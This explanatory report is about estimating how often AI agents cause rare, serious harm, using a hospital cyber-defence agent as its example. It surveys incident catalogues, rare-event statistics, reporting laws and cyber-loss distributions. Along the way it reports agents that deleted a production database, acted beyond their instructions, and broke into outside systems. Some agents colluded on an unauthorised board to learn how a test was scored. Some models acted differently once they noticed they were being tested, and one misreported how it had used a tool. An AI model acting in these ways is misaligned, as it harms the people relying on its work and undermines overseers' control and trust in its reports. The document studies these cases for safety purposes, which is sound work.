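The deletion isn't in the other two catalogues whose contents are easy to check. Shaffer Shane and colleagues stopped collecting posts six weeks earlier, and METR's public cases come only from the two developers' own publications. The Agent Incident Registry's rules would class the deletion as realised harm without an attacker, the same as a deletion that nobody could reverse. Kumar and colleagues had fields for reversibility and financial loss but left them out of their analysis because too few sources reported either.

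Nobody can calculate the added harm in the PocketOS case, because none of the entries record how much harm occurred. The harm that would have occurred without the agent's action is easier to estimate. It is close to zero, since the database would almost certainly have survived the afternoon. That estimate is much harder for an isolation, because an attack might have followed if the defender had done nothing. Crane describes rental staff facing customers whose bookings had vanished, a day of reconstructing records from payments and emails, and weeks of billing corrections still to come. If 200 firms had each spent six hours on this at 30 dollars an hour, the work would have cost 36,000 dollars. But the records don't give the number of firms, the hours, or the amount of work that the later recovery made unnecessary.

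The cause is uncertain too. Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its answer, which was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version. This may be true, but checking it would require the run record, which isn't in the public entries.

### What investigators learned from full run records

Two incidents in July 2026 left much better records because they happened during tests. In the first, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber-security evaluation. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* lists this as a single incident with 12 press reports.

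In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, not stealing the answers.

One catalogue entry can thus cover more misbehaving agents than the Agent Incident Registry has records. But the 700 agents were influencing one another, so their failures weren't independent. A share computed from these numbers wouldn't predict what a single agent does on its own.

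The other incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and some of its prompts contained mistakes. But in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions although they could have finished the task as intended. The institute had no purpose-built, real-time monitoring of the evaluation.

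The records let the UK AI Security Institute replay the situation and change one thing at a time. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling an Anthropic model its target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the same model, asked separately, often answered that attacking would be harmful. A news report could not have shown whether a model attacked because it didn't know its target was real or attacked despite knowing. However, newer models attacked less in the replays but also remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

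Run records are much better for explaining an agent's choices than for measuring the harm it did. The institute concluded that its incident caused no harm, but the AI Incident Database lists open-source maintainers and users of the code-sharing site GitHub among those harmed. Settling such a disagreement would require records from the people who may have been harmed, such as how long a maintainer spent dealing with the agent.

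### Labelled runs and the 2023 claim

Researchers have also collected records of whole runs and had people judge whether the agent behaved safely in each. *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) contains 569 runs across 27 risk scenarios, with human labels and descriptions of the risk. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 2,293 annotated runs with separate strict and lenient labels for ambiguous cases, a sensible way to handle honest disagreement. *AgentDoG* (2026) classifies runs in more detail, by the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the kind of consequence.

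These runs come from tests and constructed scenarios. If an agent in such a run sends a patient's file to the wrong address, both the patient and the address are usually made up. The label "unsafe" records a judgement that the action would be dangerous. That judgement is useful for training a monitor, but it doesn't measure damage.

Taken literally, the 2023 claim no longer holds. Thousands of runs now have risk labels, and people have labelled 184 records in the Agent Incident Registry as involving realised harm. The agent itself acted in only 124 of these. In the others, the AI was the target or a person acted on its output.

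The claim still seems right for cyber defence. None of these collections consists of a defender's actions on working networks, labelled with how each action affected the people who depended on the machines, and none estimates what would have happened otherwise. Vendors such as Microsoft may hold relevant data internally, but the closest public material is about accidents like the one at PocketOS. These accidents are relevant because a defender also holds powerful credentials and can mistake one machine for another. The hospital can use them to list failures to guard against, but not to estimate how often its own defender will fail, because that rate could be a hundred times higher or lower than a coding agent's.

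### Reporting duties for AI incidents

New laws will require some AI developers to report incidents, but the thresholds are high. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains. *How to report serious AI incidents*, a summary of the draft guidance by the law firm OlarteMoure, lists the kinds of harm that count. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report separately to the EU's AI Office.

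| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights | In practice, probably December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | August 2025 |
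| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, certain security breaches and loss of control | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to California's | January 2027 |

The Commission originally gave August 2026 as the start date for the reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The postponement covers the Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in a later one. But the third chapter also contains the rules that make a system high-risk, so the reporting duty will probably have little to apply to until those rules take effect.

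A hospital's cyber-defence agent may never count as high-risk under the Act. The Act treats certain safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cyber security. If the agent isolated a system by mistake and caused a large outage, the hospital might have to report the incident under the NIS2 directive, but outsiders would see it only as part of an anonymised total.

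California's SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. It also covers a few less extreme events, such as a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under New York's law, they will have 72 hours. The loss of PocketOS's database injured nobody and would have been far too small to be covered by either law.

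Little of what developers report will become public. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's authorities have no mandate to combine the reports or publish them, and that neither American law requires public disclosure of incidents. California's emergency-services office will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office will now receive the serious-incident reports of all providers under its exclusive supervision. This should put more of the European reports in one place, where officials, though not researchers, could look for patterns.

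### Near misses in aviation

All these duties begin after serious harm or something close to it. Aviation also collects reports of near misses. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the American aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air-traffic controllers and others report voluntarily, and NASA removes their names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, so pilots have a reason to report their own mistakes.

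As Kumar and colleagues note, NASA staff merge several reports of the same event into one incident, yet NASA still warns against using the reports to calculate rates or to estimate the total frequency of events or a stable trend. A rise in reports may mean more near misses, or it may mean that an airline has just reminded its pilots about the scheme. The reports do provide a minimum count of events and detailed accounts of how things nearly went wrong. For accident rates, aviation relies on compulsory accident reports and good records of flights and hours flown.

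The hospital could copy this division of labour. A nurse might report that the defender isolated the computer with the drug charts and that a dose was on time only because she had a printed copy. No outage log would record that. The hospital should promise not to punish her for keeping the printout, even if its rules forbid it, or staff will stop reporting such cases. The vendor should get the report too, without her name.

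Such a scheme is more informative when the hospital combines it with the random follow-up visits. Suppose the hospital estimates from the visits that isolations delay care about 400 times a year, and nurses report 40 of these delays, or about one in ten. If they report 60 the next year, the true number may have risen to 600, or the nurses may have become more willing to report. The hospital would have to repeat the visits to find out which.

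## Estimating how often serious harm occurs from few or no cases

The public catalogues don't include a count of actions, but the hospital has one for its own defender. Suppose the defender isolates 2,000 machines in its first year and nobody records a serious harm, meaning an injury to a patient. The observed rate is zero, but it isn't safe to plan on that figure, because a defender that injures a patient once in every 5,000 isolations on average would still have about a two-in-three chance of causing no injuries in a year with 2,000 isolations.

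### The bound after a clean record

The hospital can work out how high the true rate could be before a clean year would become surprising. Let $p$ be the probability that an isolation causes serious harm. If isolations are independent and $p$ stays the same, the probability that $n$ of them all pass without harm is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians conventionally call a result surprising if its probability is below 5%, so the highest rate that still fits the record solves

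$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, and therefore

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 2,000 isolations it gives 0.15%, or three injuries a year. The true rate may be much lower, but a clean year can't rule out 0.15%, because at that rate one year in 20 would pass without an injury. To support a rate of 1 in 100,000, the hospital would need 300,000 isolations without an injury, which would take 150 years.

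The same reasoning works when a few injuries have occurred. The upper bound is then the rate at which that many injuries or fewer would occur only 5% of the time.

| Injuries recorded | Bound after 2,000 isolations | Injuries a year at that rate | Isolations needed to support 1 in 100,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.15% | 3.0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 0.24% | 4.7 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 0.31% | 6.3 | 630,000 |
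| 3 | 0.39% | 7.8 | 775,000 |

A single injury in the 149th year would add another 87 years to the wait.

These figures assume that staff record every injury. If they record only one in five, the 0.15% applies only to recorded injuries, and the bound for actual injuries is five times as high, at 0.75% or 15 a year. The hospital's random follow-up visits would miss fewer injuries, but 100 visits that find none give a bound of only 3%. For serious harm, the incomplete record of all 2,000 isolations is therefore more informative than the 100 visits, unless staff record fewer than one injury in 20.

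### How much the prior decides

A bound doesn't tell a manager how many injuries to expect next year. Bayesian statistics can supply an estimate, but it requires a prior, which is a distribution that expresses how plausible each rate seemed before the defender went into service. A convenient family of priors is the Beta distribution, Beta($a$, $b$), whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. Each harmful isolation adds one to $a$, and each harmless one adds one to $b$. After $n$ harmless isolations, the expected rate is

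$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}.$$

Beta(1, 1) treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After the hospital's year without an injury, it gives an estimated rate of 1/2,002, about 0.05%, or one injury a year. Beta(1, 99999) starts from an expected rate of 1 in 100,000. The same year lowers that rate by only 2%, to 1/102,000, about 0.001%, or one injury in 51 years. The two estimates differ about fiftyfold, although the hospital's record is the same.

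Neither prior is neutral. The uniform prior implies an even chance that more than half of all isolations injure somebody, which nobody believes. The other is arithmetically the same as starting from the uniform prior and then observing 99,998 harmless isolations, so anyone who uses it should have about that much evidence. Fifty comparable hospital groups could provide it in a year if they ran the same version of the defender with the same settings and looked for injuries equally carefully. They would also have to join before anyone knew their results, because otherwise the vendor could pick the 50 customers with the fewest injuries.

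Evidence from less similar systems should get less weight. If the defender has isolated 100,000 office laptops without injuring anyone, that is only weak evidence about what happens when a drug chart disappears from a ward. If an analyst counts each laptop isolation as a hundredth of a hospital isolation, the estimate after the hospital's year without injuries is one injury in 18 months. A weight of a tenth gives one injury in six years, and a weight of a half gives one in 26 years. The hospital's data can't show which weight is right, so the analyst should publish the whole range.

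### Shared flaws, new versions and adapting attackers

Both calculations treat the 2,000 isolations as 2,000 separate trials. Suppose instead that the harm depends entirely on the type of machine, and that the hospital has 40 types. A year without harm is then good evidence about those 40 types but weak evidence about the next type the hospital buys, where the sample size is 40 and the bound is about 7%.

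A shared flaw can also make a very large sample misleading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber-security tests. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth later turned up in transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four and no others as serious.

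The average of four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million, isn't a useful failure rate because all four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The rate in those tests must have been far higher, and the average can't be used to predict what will happen in the next test with a similar error. The missing fourth incident also shows that a record can look complete when it isn't.

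A new version of the defender restarts the count. If the vendor updates it every three months, each version carries out about 500 isolations, and a record with no serious harm gives an upper bound of 0.6%. The hospital can keep part of the old record by running the stored inputs through the new version. The old outcome is still relevant where both versions make the same decision. If the new version decides differently in 30 of 2,000 cases, nobody knows how those 30 decisions would have turned out. The hospital also has to replay alarms on which the old version did nothing, because the new one may isolate some of those machines.

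Attackers can deliberately raise the rate of serious harm. An intruder who learns that the defender isolates computers after a burst of network scanning could fake such a burst from an intensive-care computer, and the defender would cause harm by isolating it. The existing record shows no serious harm, but it came from attackers who hadn't thought of this. It therefore gives no bound on how often the next attacker will succeed, and collecting more of the same records wouldn't help.

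### Lessons from very reliable systems

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that the reliability people demand of critical software is often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often at or beyond the limit of what they can demonstrate. Their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, traces the paper to a requirement that some safety-critical systems have a failure probability below $10^{-9}$ per hour. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

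The international standard IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing. But as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the standard also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

Combining two programs doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the hospital buys a second defender from another vendor and isolates a machine only when both agree. If each makes a harmful mistake in one case in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, they will both be wrong in one case in a million. But both may have learned from the same public datasets and may misread the same backup job. To find out how often they fail together, the hospital would have to test the pair as a single system on three million cases.

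Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With the binomial method described in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is no worse than human drivers. Some other comparisons required hundreds of billions of miles. Paddock told GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time. He and Kalra concluded that test driving alone couldn't provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

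*Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. The distance is close to the one in RAND's simplest case. But Waymo collected most of the evidence after it began carrying passengers, and it kept using the new data to improve its software, so the miles weren't all driven by the same version of the system. The injury figure is more useful than a bound on deaths because injuries are common enough to count.

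A vendor with 150 customers like the hospital could similarly collect data on 300,000 isolations in a year. But it would have to deploy the defender first, and the 150 hospitals would share the risk that the rate of serious harm was too high.

**Conservative Bayesian inference** is a partial reply to this pessimism. The analyst doesn't have to choose a full prior and only states a belief that the evidence can support, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000". The calculation then uses the least favourable of all the priors that fit this belief. If $\theta$ is the confidence that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$, then after $n$ harmless actions the probability that the rate is at most some higher value $q$ is at least

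$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-q)^n}.$$

The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the remaining 10% just above $q$. This makes the good and bad possibilities as hard to tell apart as the stated belief allows.

With $\theta=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.00001$ and 2,000 harmless isolations, the hospital can be 95% sure that the rate is below about 0.04%, or 0.8 injuries a year. This is about a quarter of the rule-of-three bound. The Beta(1, 99999) prior would give a bound of 0.003%, but only because it contains many more assumptions. To be 95% sure of a rate below 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need about 8,300 harmless isolations, which would take about four years, compared with 15 years under the rule of three.

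However, 2,000 harmless isolations don't increase the hospital's confidence in the original figure of 1 in 100,000. In the least favourable case, if the true rate is higher than that, it is only slightly higher, and harmless isolations are almost equally likely. The method also still assumes independent actions and complete records, and somebody has to justify the 90%.

### Making rare failures common in a simulation

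Simulated isolations are much cheaper than real ones, but simply running more of them is still wasteful when harm is rare. **Importance sampling** makes the dangerous situations more frequent and then corrects for having done so. If $f(x)$ is the real probability of situation $x$, $g(x)$ its probability in the simulation, and $h(x)$ is 1 when harm follows and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate from $n$ runs is

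$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(x_i)\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

Suppose an isolation can injure a patient only if the ward's second computer is down for maintenance, which happens in 1 isolation in 10,000 according to the hospital's logs. The analyst simulates 1,000 isolations with the second computer down in half of them, and 50 of those 500 lead to an injury. The analyst gives each injury a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. If the computer had been down only as often as in the logs, 1,000 runs would almost certainly have produced no injuries. But if maintenance is really ten times as common as the logs record, the estimate will be ten times too low. The estimate also leaves out injuries from any cause that wasn't included in the simulation.

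Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this method to estimate how often language models give harmful answers. They first showed that testing each question only once is misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when they took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

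To reduce the number of samples needed, they altered the model's internal activations so that it refused less often, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. The estimates generally matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. For much rarer answers, there were too few direct samples to check the estimates.

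Rewording a question sometimes greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer, even when the new wording wasn't meant to trick the model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. An estimate that is accurate for one situation can therefore be far off for another that looks almost the same.

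**Splitting** estimates the probability of a rare event by simulating a series of less rare ones that lead to it. An analyst could simulate 1,000 isolations up to the point where a ward loses its drug chart, keep the 100 that come closest to a missed dose, copy each ten times, and continue them with new random events. If one run in ten passes at each of five such stages, the final probability is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. This takes about 5,000 partial runs, whereas 5,000 ordinary runs would probably produce no injury.

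Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applied splitting to the internal activations of language models. It used a benchmark from Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), where the task is to estimate how often a particular rare token (a word or part of a word) is a model's most likely next token. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities, which range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, by running about 4.3 billion random inputs.

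Wu and Hilton had tried importance sampling on the inputs, which often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. They also fitted a distribution to the model's activations and calculated the probability from that, which avoids zeros but tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu found that splitting had less bias, although its errors varied more from token to token. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the older method of fitting activations scored better. A hospital might also prefer that method, since underestimating the rate of injuries is usually worse than overestimating it.

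These experiments were much simpler than what a working defender faces. The models had only one to four layers, the inputs were random tokens, and the "failure" was a single token. The reference values for the lowest probabilities are also uncertain, because an event with a probability of one in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion trials.

### Extrapolating from the highest-risk queries

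Developers can test thousands of queries before release, but users may send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small sample of queries to try to predict how risky the worst query in a large set would be. They estimated the probability that each sampled query would make the model produce a certain harmful output, then fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities to show how the risk grows with the number of queries.

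Under their model, $-\ln p$ for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing harmful output, and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. $-\ln p$ therefore falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 queries would produce harmful output about 2% of the time.

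Jones and colleagues tested this mainly with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries, was too low 72% of the time. Some of the errors were very large, and the average error was about a factor of 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). The forecasts are therefore better suited to deciding which risks to investigate than to setting a precise limit.

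The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, so it can't account for an attacker who adapts. The forecasts also covered at most about a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Angell and colleagues later combined similar forecasts with their importance sampling. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded questions to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, with good results. That was a much easier test, because the two groups came from the same pool and were of similar size.

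### Agents that act over many steps

None of these rare-event studies tested agents that carry out long tasks. Jones and colleagues studied "actions" such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but the model only chose between two written options. They acknowledge that it might behave differently in more open-ended situations. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but tested only single answers from models that don't reason before they reply.

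Their formula multiplies together one correction per turn, which could cause serious problems in long runs. If the unsafe version of an agent is only 10% more likely than the original to take each of 200 steps, the corrections multiply to a factor of nearly 200 million. A few runs with unusually large weights could then determine the whole estimate. Splitting may suit a defender better, since testers can save the state of an emulated network, copy it and continue from there. They would still need a good measure of how close an unfinished run is to causing harm.

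The closest test on agents used ordinary sampling. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took the beginnings of real conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. Across three models, the forecasts correlated strongly with the actual rates. But for one of those models, GPT-5.4, using the previous model's rates as the forecast worked about as well overall. The simulation did better mainly for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

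Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", where the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

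For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 runs from OpenAI staff. A second model simulated the agents' tools, with access to the original run and a copy of the code from that time. Another model did no better than chance at telling the real runs from the simulated ones. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to test a defender without running it on a live network, although a hospital would also have to simulate what nurses do when a computer goes offline.

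Realistic runs are still limited by sample size. If a type of failure never appeared in 120,000 independent runs, the rule of three would still put the upper bound on its rate at 1 in 40,000. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. They propose oversampling risky cases and correcting for it, but leave this to future work.

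### Judging risk by what a system can do

Methods based on counting failures are not yet much use for the most extreme harms. To support a claim that its catastrophe rate is below 1 in 10,000 per month, a company would need 30,000 months without a catastrophe. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even for the coming months.

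Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misaligned models on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Several of the claims use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", which express judgements rather than measured frequencies.

METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review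 is an informed second opinion rather than an independent measurement, because it was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report.

An argument from limited capabilities can support a much lower rate of harm than a clean record can, but it has to be reassessed whenever the system becomes more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

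The hospital can use the same kind of argument on a small scale. If the defender isn't permitted to disconnect drug pumps, the hospital doesn't need 300,000 harmless isolations to conclude that the defender will rarely disconnect one. But this conclusion depends on the permissions being set correctly, and Anthropic's four incidents happened in tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The hospital should therefore order the defender to isolate a spare pump, check that the command fails, and repeat the test after every update.

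## Estimating how large the losses could be

The hospital group expects a serious intrusion about once every 20 years. Its yearly budget for such losses should be that rate times the average loss, but the average is hard to estimate because cyber losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large cases make up much of the total. When the insurer AXA XL analysed more than 300 of its claims, 88% of the losses came from claims above 1 million dollars, according to FF News' *Large Loss Claims Account for 88% of All Its Global Cyber Losses*. The broker Willis reviewed 5,500 claims on which insurers had paid about 1 billion dollars in total, and the largest loss was above 500 million dollars, according to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026).

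### Why the average misleads

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If $m$ is the smallest loss in the tail, the probability that a loss exceeds $x$ is

$$P(X>x)=\left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^a.$$

The smaller the exponent $a$, the more common very large losses are. The mean is

$$\frac{a}{a-1}\,m$$

when $a$ is above 1, and infinite when $a$ is 1 or less. Suppose a serious intrusion costs the hospital group at least 5 million dollars. At $a=1.3$ the mean is 4.3 times that minimum, or about 22 million. At $a=1.1$ it is 11 times the minimum, or 55 million. The yearly budget is 1.1 million in the first case and 2.75 million in the second.

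Every individual loss can be finite even when the mean is infinite. The average of the recorded losses then never settles on one value, because a larger collection tends to include larger extremes. At $a=0.8$, ten times as many records typically give an average about 1.8 times as high.

Even when the mean is finite, it is easy to underestimate. At $a=1.1$, the largest 2% of losses account for 70% of the mean. A sample of 50 cases has a 36% chance of including none of these losses. Its average will then be about 3.4 times the minimum loss, when the true mean is 11 times the minimum, and nothing in the records would indicate the error.

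The analyst also has to estimate $a$ from the same few cases. With $k$ cases in the tail, the standard error is about $a/\sqrt{k}$. For 50 cases and an estimate of 1.2, the 95% interval runs from about 0.87 to 1.53, so the analyst can't tell whether the mean is finite. With the same estimate, ruling out an infinite mean would take about 140 cases. Real collections often have fewer. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study* has 56 claims of 5 million dollars or more among 235 claims from large firms, and 66 claims of that size among 8,936 from smaller firms.

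Nobody can lose an infinite amount, so an analyst can cap the losses in the model. If the hospital's loss can't exceed 1 billion dollars, the mean is about 14 million at $a=1.53$ and 43 million at $a=0.87$. Raising the cap to 10 billion hardly changes the first figure but increases the second to 70 million. When the tail is heavy enough, the mean depends a great deal on the analyst's choice of cap.

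### What the loss records contain

For incidents from 2015 to 2024 with a published loss figure, the Cyentia Institute reports a median loss of $603,000 and a mean of $14 million, 23 times the median. The top 5% of losses exceeded $32 million.

Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses 69,683 American insurance claims for incidents from January 2019 to October 2025. It counts each loss as the deductible plus what the insurer paid or set aside. The median loss is 83,000 dollars, 10% of losses exceed 920,000, and 2.5% exceed 5 million. Verizon chose not to publish the average and disclosed only that it has seven figures, so it must be at least 12 times the median and higher than about 90% of the losses. IBM (2026) reports an average of 4.99 million dollars per breach among 602 organisations, which is 60 times Verizon's median. The two studies cover different organisations and count different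 costs, but much of the gap could come from comparing an average with a median.

Verizon's study leaves out the roughly 45% of claims that had no recorded payout, which raises the median. About 0.7% of claims reached the policy limit, so the true loss in those cases was probably larger than the payout. Verizon considers this share too small to matter much, which is reasonable for the median but not for the mean, because the mean depends heavily on those few claims.

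Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims*, reports that the loss-modelling company Cyberwrite compared 26 well-documented incidents with Verizon's figures and found losses up to 140 times the top claims benchmark, the level that 2.5% of claims exceed. Cyberwrite, which sells its models to insurers, concludes that many organisations are underinsured. They may be, but the worst cases in a heavy tail lie far above any such level. At $a=1.1$, about one in 230 of the losses above a threshold is more than 140 times the threshold, even if every record is complete.

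The same confusion can make a tail look too small. Cyentia found that the 90th percentile of losses had risen to 28.5 million dollars by 2024, which means the largest 10% of losses started at that amount. Geneva Association (2026), an insurers' research body, describes what appears to be the same figure as an average within the top 10%. At $a=1.3$, that average would be about 120 million dollars.

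Cyentia's 2020 study of extreme cyber losses covered 103 events from 2015 to 2019, with a median loss of $47 million and a total of $18 billion. One malware campaign, NotPetya, accounted for nearly a fifth of the total. The study counts each NotPetya victim as a separate event, so it has fewer than 103 independent cases. *A Tale of Two Tails*, a Cyentia talk abstract, announces a 2026 edition of the study.

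Events with signs of a botched response had a median loss of 109 million dollars, compared with 39 million for the rest. Faster responses might have reduced the losses, but some of the difference may exist because journalists and courts have more reason to look for mistakes after a huge loss.

### Whether cyber losses have an infinite mean

Economists who fit Pareto tails to public loss databases have often found exponents below 1, across many kinds of incident and over many years. The 2020 Cyentia figures also suggest an exponent below 1, at about 0.7, since just over a quarter of the events exceeded 100 million dollars and five reached 1 billion. But with only five events that large, any exponent from about 0.4 to 1.2 would fit.

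Other researchers have shown that the estimate depends on the statistical method and on which records the analyst trusts. The estimate could also be misleading if larger losses are more likely to be disclosed. Suppose the true exponent is 1.1 and a loss ten times as large is 1.6 times as likely to become public. The public records would then have an exponent of about 0.9, and a finite mean would look infinite. Insurance data have the opposite bias because policy limits cut off the largest losses.

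The dispute matters most to anyone who wants to pool the risk. When the exponent is above 1, ten hospitals that split their losses equally each face a smaller chance of a very large bill. When it is 0.8, each hospital's chance is about 1.6 times what it would be without pooling, because a disaster at any one hospital is large enough to hurt all ten. Pal, Huang and colleagues (2021) similarly find that pooling works for cyber risks that aren't catastrophic, and argue that catastrophic ones may need government intervention.

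Analysts who agree on the data can still disagree about how large the rarest losses could be. *Cyber modelling masks scale of potential losses, study finds*, an article on Risk.net, reports that a researcher at the EU's securities regulator applied several models to the same losses at financial firms and got "wildly differing" estimates. Verizon's published figures are enough to reproduce this disagreement. A Pareto curve with an exponent of 0.82 and a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, can both pass exactly through Verizon's 10% and 2.5% points.

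| Loss above | Pareto | Lognormal |
|---|---:|---:|
| $5 million | 1 in 40 | 1 in 40 |
| $100 million | 1 in 470 | 1 in 1,300 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 45,000 |

Unlike the Pareto curve, the lognormal curve has a finite mean. The claims can't show which curve is right, because they don't record the full size of losses above policy limits, which is where the two curves differ.

### One fault at many customers

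A defender's own mistakes are harder to price because they have almost no claims history. Willis found that AI was not yet a stand-alone driver of cyber claims, according to Insurance Journal. The closest match in Verizon's data is probably software supply-chain incidents, which include crippling bugs in critical software. They make up only 2% of claims, but their median is $252,666 and the top 2.5% exceed $100 million. Because of policy limits, these figures again don't show the full loss.

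Faults in widely used software are expensive because they affect many customers. In Cyentia's 2021 study of the 50 largest incidents that affected several organisations, the median cost was $90 million, and one incident spread to 800 other organisations.

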